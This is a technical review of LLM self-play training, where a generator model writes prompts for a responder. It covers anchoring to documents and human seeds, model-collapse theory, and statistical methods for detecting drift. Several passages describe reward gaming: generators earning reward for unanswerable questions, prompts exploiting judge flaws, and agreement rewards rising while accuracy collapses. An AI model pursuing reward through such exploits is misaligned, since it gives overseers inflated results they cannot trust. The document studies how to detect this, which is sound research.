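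One passage gives the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance between the Earth and the Sun. After 50 training steps, the generator produced a question about the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. After 480 steps, it produced a question about a fictional alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The question gave the moon's size and distance and asked for the distance to the star. The answer, about 149.6 million km, is still in the passage, but the responder has to calculate it using proportions.

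For a readable question with solve rate p, the generator's reward is

exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

This is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.82 when p is 0.25, and 0.04 when p is 0 or 1. A question in an unreadable format earns −0.1.

#### A reference answer can still be wrong

SPICE counts a question as valid if a program can read its format. The generator is instructed to write questions that the responder can solve without the passage, but the algorithm doesn't check this or whether the passage supports the answer. Lu and colleagues' search loop is stricter, because a question enters training only if a model can answer it from the documents.

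A generator working from an article might ask "Which material did the author test last?" and give four options. Without the article, the responder can only guess, so it will be right a quarter of the time. Over eight attempts, such a question gives the generator an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.32 for a good question that the responder solves 90% of the time. Using documents therefore doesn't remove the incentive to write unanswerable questions, and multiple choice makes it stronger.

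#### With and without documents

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 35.8 across 11 mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks before training. It reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so self-play alone produced about 60% of the gain. The comparison can't show how much of the remaining gain came from new subject matter and how much from better answers, because removing the documents removes both.

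SPICE's lead over R-Zero was smaller when a second group ran both methods. In Liu and colleagues' main results, SPICE scored 44.9 and R-Zero 39.5 on the 4B model, a lead of 5.4 points. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reran both methods in *WIST*, using only mathematical documents for SPICE, and the lead fell to 1.2 points. Across the four models that both groups tested, SPICE's average lead was 3.8 points in Liu and colleagues' results and 1.3 in the rerun.

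Some of the original scores also look odd. On the 8-billion-parameter OctoThinker model, SPICE's score exactly equals the best competing score on 7 of the 11 benchmarks, even though the best competitor varies by benchmark. That is very unlikely to be chance, so the smaller estimate is safer.

### Web pages and knowledge graphs

WIST finds documents on the web, so it doesn't need a prepared collection. Its developers name a subject, such as mathematics, and the model divides it into narrower topics. The algorithm searches for pages on each topic, then runs a loop like SPICE's. It returns more often to topics that recently produced questions of intermediate difficulty. With WIST, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 33.3 to 43.1 on the same 11 benchmarks, compared with 41.8 for SPICE and 40.6 for R-Zero.

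Facts can also anchor generation without any surrounding text. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran Lu and colleagues' search loop and found that only 8.3% of its early questions passed the validity check. Their own generator starts from a chain of linked facts from Wikidata instead of an answer alone. Given the chain Einstein, ETH Zurich, Zurich, Switzerland, Bern, it writes a question that leads along the chain to Bern. Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 49.4 over seven question-answering benchmarks with their system, compared with 44.9 with the original. Part of the gain may come from another change, which gives partial credit for wrong answers that mention entities on the chain.

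A varied set of documents doesn't guarantee varied questions. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) reports that models asked to write questions about a passage keep returning to its most striking part. Asking for four different questions at once reduced this but didn't eliminate it. The paper recommends giving the generator a particular sentence or fact to ask about, though the resulting questions may be narrower.

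### How seeds shape the prompts

In their survey, Yu, Mou and colleagues tested how human seeds change what a generator writes before any training. They took 175 human-written instructions from Self-Instruct, an older dataset, and had models write 1,000 prompts under each of several conditions.

Without human seed prompts, each model's output was concentrated in a different part of the range of possible prompts. DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5 produced the most varied sets, with Vendi scores of 12.0 and 11.1, or roughly a dozen distinct kinds of prompt. The human seeds scored 20.0. Adding seeds moved the generated prompts closer to the human ones and usually made them more varied.

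Variety depended heavily on how the generator used the seeds. Showing it a few seeds at a time, or having it rewrite a single seed, gave about as much variety as the seeds themselves. Drawing on the whole seed set gave a higher variety score, 29.1. But a set of 1,000 prompts has more room for variety than a set of 175, so this doesn't prove that the generator became more varied than people. The experiment also didn't measure whether the prompts were useful for training.

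#### Passing on gaps and biases

Suppose the writing requests in a seed set include many business emails and no letters of condolence. The generator will probably write more email requests than other kinds, and it may never request a condolence letter. If email requests then earn slightly more reward than others, their share will grow with training.

Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that a loop could amplify the biases of its seeds in this way, and that benchmark scores might not reveal it at first. They pose this as an open question and don't measure it.

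Other experiments show that anchors steer what the responder learns. When Yu, Liang and colleagues gave R-Few human questions from one subject, the responder usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics questions also helped across subjects. Liu and colleagues trained SPICE separately on each of their document collections.

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
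| No training | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematical pages only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General material only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

Mathematical pages alone barely improved general reasoning, but an overall average can hide this. The overall average calculated from the two subject scores for mathematical pages is about 44.8 (Liu and colleagues list 43.2), almost the same as the 44.9 from using both collections.

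### What the theory of model collapse predicts

A separate line of research covers models trained repeatedly on their own output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the earlier data with each round's synthetic data and adding each round's synthetic data to the original data and all the earlier synthetic data.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from d input features. The first model learns from T real examples. It then writes new target values for the same inputs, with fresh random noise of variance σ², and the next model learns from those. After n rounds, the expected errors are

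replacing: n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

After ten rounds, the error is 10 times the first model's if data are replaced and 1.55 times if they accumulate. When data accumulate, round i supplies only 1/i of the training set, so its noise contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The sum in the second formula therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, for any number of rounds.

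Gerstgrasser and colleagues found much the same pattern in small language models. They trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which served as the "real" data. The models' error on held-out stories rose each round when new text replaced the old text, but not when it was added to the old text. Models trained on a purely synthetic set of the same size as the accumulated one still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger training set doesn't explain the difference. In an image model, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared from the faces it generated.

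Other results support keeping some real data. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023) proves that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data is large enough. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, reduced the damage to a 125-million-parameter model by replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in every round.

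*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the result from Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because they use "collapse" for an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* uses the word for a higher error than the same amount of purely real data would give. Training on a mixture can keep the error bounded and still give a worse model than training on real data alone.

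### What changes when a reward selects the prompts

The π²/6 bound doesn't carry over to a co-evolving generator, because several of its assumptions fail.

- The inputs stay the same in every round, and the model rewrites only the target values. A generator changes the inputs.
- All the synthetic data enter the training set. A self-play loop selects prompts by reward, and that selection can favor impossible questions or judge errors.
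- Each round adds independent noise, which averages out as data accumulate. Errors that earn reward push in the same direction every time, so they don't.
- The original data stay in the set. R-Zero has no human data to keep, and each round replaces its questions with new ones.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round of their model, a generator produces K samples, a selector picks one with probability proportional to e^reward, and the next generator learns to imitate the picks. If K is very large, each round multiplies a sample's probability by e^reward and then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

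Suppose two kinds of prompt start out equally common and their rewards differ by 0.1. After 10 rounds, the kind with the higher reward is 2.7 times as common, and after 50 rounds it is 148 times as common. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength 1/t would give the same result after t rounds, so the effective penalty weakens with each round. Eventually only the samples with the highest reward remain. A real generator may not settle on one set, because its reward changes as the responder learns.

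A reward can also distort the mix of topics even if it doesn't measure topic. Ferbach and colleagues trained a model on pictures of ten kinds of object, then retrained it on the generated pictures that a classifier was most confident about. The mix of the ten kinds became increasingly uneven. When the training data contained two real pictures for every selected one, the mix stayed roughly even and the reward still rose.

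#### How much human data the guarantee requires

Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on drift when real data are mixed in. If λ is the ratio of selected synthetic data to real data, the KL divergence from the real distribution is at most

−log(1 − λ(K − 1))

The theorem holds only if λ is less than 1/(K − 1), meaning that less than 1/K of the training set can be synthetic. That limit is one half when the selector chooses between two samples and one eighth when it chooses among eight. Self-play loops usually rely on a much larger share of generated prompts, so the theorem doesn't limit their drift, though the mixture may still help them.

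The reward can also be wrong. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that a model trained only on selected synthetic data is vulnerable when the selection conflicts with what users want. According to *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025), small errors in the reward can make retraining unstable, but suitable regularization makes it stable.

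Selection can also protect a loop if it measures something useful. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on their own text for ten generations. They measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score peaked at 0.47 within the first three generations and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Keeping a random 70% of the text didn't sustain the structure, but keeping the best 70% did. A separate model judged quality by whether readers could answer questions about a passage, summarize it and find it consistent. None of the models wrote training prompts for another, but the result suggests that an anchor and a good validity filter serve different purposes.

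### The cost of staying close

An anchor strong enough to stop all drift would also stop useful drift. This happened in *CompassPlay*, where the generator learned to copy its reference theorem. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the guaranteed improvement in reward also falls to zero as the synthetic share of the data does.

R-Few varies the number of human questions in each instruction to try to avoid this. If each number from zero to five is equally likely, one instruction in six contains none, so the generator can still explore. Yu, Liang and colleagues didn't test other settings, and the best one probably depends on the model and the subject.

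Too little outside material is also a problem. *Tool-R0* notes that self-play often levels off near the limit of what the shared starting model knows, and proposes external signals as a remedy. Documents can supply new facts, but SPICE uses only those that fit a short, checkable answer. A book of speeches could inspire a good request for a wedding toast without containing an answer that a program could check responses against.

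Human sources can also make a method look better than it is. Web pages may include benchmark questions, so some of the gain could come from having seen those questions. Li, Li and colleagues block certain websites partly for this reason.

For a chat assistant, the natural anchors are requests from its current users. These reflect both what people want and what they think the assistant can do. Someone who has seen it fail at long legal documents will stop asking about them. A generator that stays close to such requests would give the responder little practice at the tasks people would bring to a better assistant.

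## How can drift be detected during training?

Anchors slow drift but don't measure it. The loop's own reward is the easiest signal to watch, but it doesn't measure drift either. R-Zero's generator gets the highest reward when half of the responder's answers match its most common answer. If the generator learns to hit that target, its reward looks the same whether it is writing new geometry problems, one old exercise with new numbers, or unanswerable questions.

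The responder's reward can be just as misleading. When Pu and colleagues removed their filter, the agreement reward approached its maximum while accuracy fell to almost zero. Wu and colleagues trained a search agent whose reward rose and then declined, but its scores on held-out questions kept improving. They think the generated questions were probably getting harder.

Developers therefore need measurements from outside the training loop. Almost all the evidence on which ones work comes from experiments on mathematics and code with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

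### A monitoring routine

The routine below combines checks that researchers have mostly used separately. No published experiment appears to have tested the whole combination.

Before training, developers set aside human prompts in several categories, save a copy of the starting responder, and choose an auditing model that the loop doesn't train. After each round, they do the following.

1. Test the responder on the held-out human prompts and record the score for each category.
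2. Draw 200 random prompts from the generator's raw output and another 200 from those that passed the filter. The auditor judges whether each one is valid, and people check some of its judgements.
3. Get independent answers to the valid prompts. Compare the responder's average reward inside the loop with the share of its answers that are really correct.
4. Give the same prompts to the saved copy of the responder.
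5. Measure how far the generated prompts are from human ones.
6. If a measurement crosses a limit chosen before the run, draw a fresh sample and read the prompts. If the problem is still there, stop and return to an earlier checkpoint.

Step 2 needs both samples because a filter can make matters worse, as R-Zero's did. In step 3, if the average reward is 0.70 and the true accuracy is 0.45, the gap of 0.25 means the loop is rewarding many wrong answers. For open-ended prompts, people would have to rate the responses instead.

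The categories in step 1 matter because an average can hide a collapse, as it did in one of Pu and colleagues' runs. If one category out of ten falls by 20 points and the other nine each rise by 2, the average falls by only 0.2.

Using the same held-out prompts every time also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a category has 100 prompts, and between two rounds the responder goes from right to wrong on 12 and from wrong to right on 4. The score falls by 8 points, with a margin of error of just under 8. With a different 100 prompts each time, the margin would be about 14.

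### Harder prompts or a weaker responder?

A falling solve rate can mean that the prompts are harder or that the responder is worse. Testing a saved, unchanging copy of the responder on prompts from different rounds can distinguish the two. Suppose the responder being trained solves half the prompts in round one and half in round five. If the saved copy solves 50% of the round-one prompts but only 30% of the round-five prompts, the prompts have become harder and the responder has improved enough to still solve half of them. If the copy solves half of both sets, neither the prompts' difficulty nor the responder's ability has changed much.

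Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) used this method on Absolute Zero in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*. They took 800 questions from different stages of training, all about the output of Python programs. Two fixed 7-billion-parameter models, one trained by Absolute Zero and the other its starting model, answered each question eight times. On questions from later in training, solve rates were lower and answers were longer. Because both models were fixed, a weakening responder can't be the cause.

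The result covers only one system and one type of coding task. Harder questions also aren't necessarily more useful. In a majority-vote loop, a fixed model's solve rate could also fall because more questions were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so this check should be run alongside the validity audit.

Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model for one hard programming problem by having it write and solve related ones. At each training step, the original model and the current responder attempted the same new problems. In the run they show, the current responder came to outperform the original. They plot its score on the target problem separately, because getting better at generated problems doesn't guarantee getting better at the target problem.

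### What an audit of 200 prompts can detect

Suppose an auditor judges 40% of 200 random prompts valid. The standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) ≈ 0.035

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 7 points. The share in the full set of prompts is therefore probably between 33% and 47%, if the auditor makes no mistakes.

That is precise enough to catch a collapse like R-Zero's, where the share of valid questions almost halved in five rounds, but not a small decline. Both audits have sampling error, so when the share is near 40%, the difference between them has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 35%, each audit would need nearly 1,500 prompts.

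Small samples are better for finding new kinds of failure. If 1% of prompts exploit some flaw in the judge, a sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them, though someone still has to recognize it.

#### When the auditor makes mistakes

An auditing model adds its own errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that uses two error rates. They apply it to judgements of answers, but it works the same way for prompts. Let q₁ be the share of valid prompts that the auditor accepts and q₀ the share of invalid prompts that it rejects. Then

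true share = (observed share + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If an auditor correctly labels 90% of valid prompts (q₁ = 0.9) and 70% of invalid ones (q₀ = 0.7), an observed valid share of 40% implies a true share of only about 17%. The auditor's errors also make changes look smaller. If the true share fell from 80% to 40%, the observed share would fall from 78% to 54%.

The error rates are estimated from prompts that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. With 100 valid and 100 invalid labelled prompts, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives a margin of about 17 points in the example, instead of 7. Auditing thousands more prompts would narrow this margin only so far, because much of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

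Measuring the auditor's error rates once and using them for the whole run is safe only if the auditor is equally accurate on early and late prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on answers from two models and found large differences in the judges' accuracy between the two. It measured accuracy as q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 on the first model's answers and 0.18 on the second's. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better.

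The same could happen between rounds. Suppose true validity falls from 60% to 50%, but the auditor's q₀ also drops from 0.9 to 0.6 because the later flaws are subtler. If q₁ stays at 0.9, the observed share rises from 58% to 65%. Developers should therefore have people label some prompts from each period they want to compare.

### Two ways to measure distance from human prompts

#### Train a classifier

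If a classifier can't tell generated prompts from human ones, the two sets are similar in every way it can learn to recognize. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) turns this idea into a statistical test, which could be applied to prompts.

1. Collect 1,000 human and 1,000 generated prompts, and label each by its source.
2. Shuffle them and put half aside.
3. Train a classifier on the other half to predict the source.
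4. Measure its accuracy on the 1,000 prompts set aside.

If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should be close to 50%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so anything above about 52.6% would be statistically significant at the 5% level. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would reach significance about 94% of the time. With only 200 test prompts, it would reach significance about 41% of the time.

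The classifier also estimates the probability that each prompt was generated, so developers can read the prompts with the highest probabilities. These may share something trivial, such as always beginning with "Let". Developers can make this less likely by first matching the two sets for length and format. The classifier's accuracy stops being useful once it nears 100%, because the prompts can then drift further without changing it.

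#### Compare average similarities

A kernel two-sample test doesn't train a classifier. It starts with embeddings of the prompts and a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of any two embeddings. One common choice is exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between the embeddings and s sets the scale. It gives 1 for identical embeddings and nearly 0 for distant ones. The test then computes the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

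MMD² = (average similarity among generated prompts) + (average among human prompts) − 2 × (average between the two sets)

If these averages are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.35, the value is 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.70 = 0.10. To test whether chance could explain this value, a program pools all the prompts, splits them at random into two new sets and recomputes it, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random splits give 0.10 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

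The result depends on which features the kernel compares. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) shows that a poorly chosen embedding can give two different distributions a discrepancy of zero. With an embedding that mainly reflects topic, for example, the discrepancy could stay low even as more prompts leave out necessary conditions.

A statistically significant difference may also be too small to matter. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) applied a kernel test to text from language models, comparing characters or tokens instead of embeddings. After one short pass of fine-tuning, lasting 42 steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. A generator changes in every round, so with enough prompts a sensitive test will nearly always find a difference, which makes the size of the discrepancy more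 useful than the p-value.

Comparing two random sets of human prompts gives a baseline for judging how large a measured difference is. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such baselines in a benchmark for text generators. It also shows why whole sets need to be compared. Replacing 512 different texts with 512 copies of one passage improved two standard measures. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to another model, fell from 15.14 to 6.43, and the variety of words within each text rose slightly. Both measures score texts one at a time, so neither could detect that all 512 were the same. In the MMD formula, which compares texts with each other, the average similarity among the generated texts would be 1.

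### Which signals give early warning?

The best evidence for an early warning sign of drift comes from *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which followed one training run of a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and ended at 28.9%. Reward variance, entropy and two measures of wording diversity fluctuated without signalling the decline.

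Their own signal measures how much new material each round adds to the one before. They train a small language model, with 160 million parameters, on the previous round's questions and answers. They then measure its prediction error on the new round's text and subtract its error on the previous round's. If the difference is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one didn't. They treat a drop below a tenth of the first-round difference as a warning.

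In six self-training methods, the alarm came one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues also compared rules for when to stop, and required the signal to stay low for two rounds.

| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average round chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to round 15 | 39.0% | 15.0 |
| Stop when little is new | 46.3% | 6.3 |
| Stop when held-out accuracy stops improving | 47.0% | 7.7 |
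| Best checkpoint, chosen in hindsight | 47.2% | 7.7 |

The novelty signal did almost as well as held-out testing without using any held-out answers. Held-out testing can't give advance warning because it has to wait for two rounds without improvement, but developers can then go back to the best checkpoint.

All six runs eventually declined, so they can't show how often the alarm would stop a run that was going to keep improving. When training switched from mathematics to code, the alarm came two rounds after the peak until Wang and colleagues refitted the small model on the new task. A generator that slid into nonsense might not trigger the alarm, because nonsense is hard to predict and would look new. It is also unclear which loop the 15-round run used. It is labelled R-Zero in the main text but a simpler "Vanilla" loop in the appendix, where a separate R-Zero run peaked in round nine.

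Evidence is mixed on whether falling entropy signals drift. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends watching for a steady fall in entropy and a collapse in the spread of rewards. It reports that such signals usually appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. These signals may detect a model that has suddenly stopped varying its answers but miss prompts that slowly lose their value. Entropy can also fall in a useful run, as Chae and colleagues found with Absolute Zero.

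The gap between internal reward and true accuracy is a promising signal of drift, but how early it widens is less certain. In the leaky-filter experiment, Pu and colleagues saw it widen at a leak rate that barely affected held-out accuracy. Because they compared separate runs late in training, this shows that the gap is sensitive to small leaks but doesn't establish that it widens several rounds before a collapse.

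R-Zero's label accuracy fell from the start, even in rounds that helped the responder, so nobody could have known at what accuracy to stop training. The two distance tests could plausibly warn of a decline, but no published self-play experiment appears to have tested whether they do. Yoshiyama and colleagues logged several related measures, including rejected prompts, entropy and similarity to the target problem, but used them only for analysis.

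### False alarms

Useful prompts can also move away from human ones, as eva's did. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, the generated problems became less similar to the target after an early peak, but on many targets the responder improved within 10 to 20 steps and kept the gain.

Distance is easier to interpret alongside the other measurements.

| Distance from human prompts | Audited validity | Held-out scores | Likely explanation |
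|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | Rising | A useful curriculum |
| Rising | Falling | Steady | Flawed prompts that haven't yet done visible harm |
| Rising | Steady | Falling in some categories | Too much practice on a narrow set of skills |
| Steady | Steady | Falling | Repetition, wrong labels or errors in the judge |

Checking many categories also produces false alarms. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will go off in 40% of rounds even when nothing is wrong. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per test reduces that to about 5%, but makes real declines harder to detect. When a test raises an alarm, repeating it on fresh prompts is usually a better first response than stopping the run.

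### Held-out prompts wear out

Each time developers change the loop in response to a held-out score, they fit it a little more closely to the held-out prompts. Suppose they try 20 versions of a filter, all of which give a true accuracy of 50%, and test each on 500 prompts. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 54% by luck. Testing all 20 on the same 500 prompts would make the errors partly shared, which would reduce the effect but not remove it.

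*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the amount of test data needed. To measure T models to within ε, with at most a probability δ of any error larger than that, developers need

ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²)

test examples if they choose all the models in advance. For ten models, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1,200. If each result influences the next model, the formula no longer gives this guarantee. Using a new test set every time restores it, but requires ten times as many examples, about 12,000.

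*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a method that lets analysts reuse one held-out test set many times by limiting what they learn from it. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains that the method reports results from the training data unless they disagree with results from the held-out data, in which case it uses the held-out data. Each disagreement reveals a little about the held-out set, so the set eventually stops being a reliable test.

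A simpler precaution is to keep two sets of human-written prompts. Developers can test the model on the first set after every round and regularly replace some of its prompts with new ones. They use the second set only after choosing the final model, and don't make further changes based on the result.
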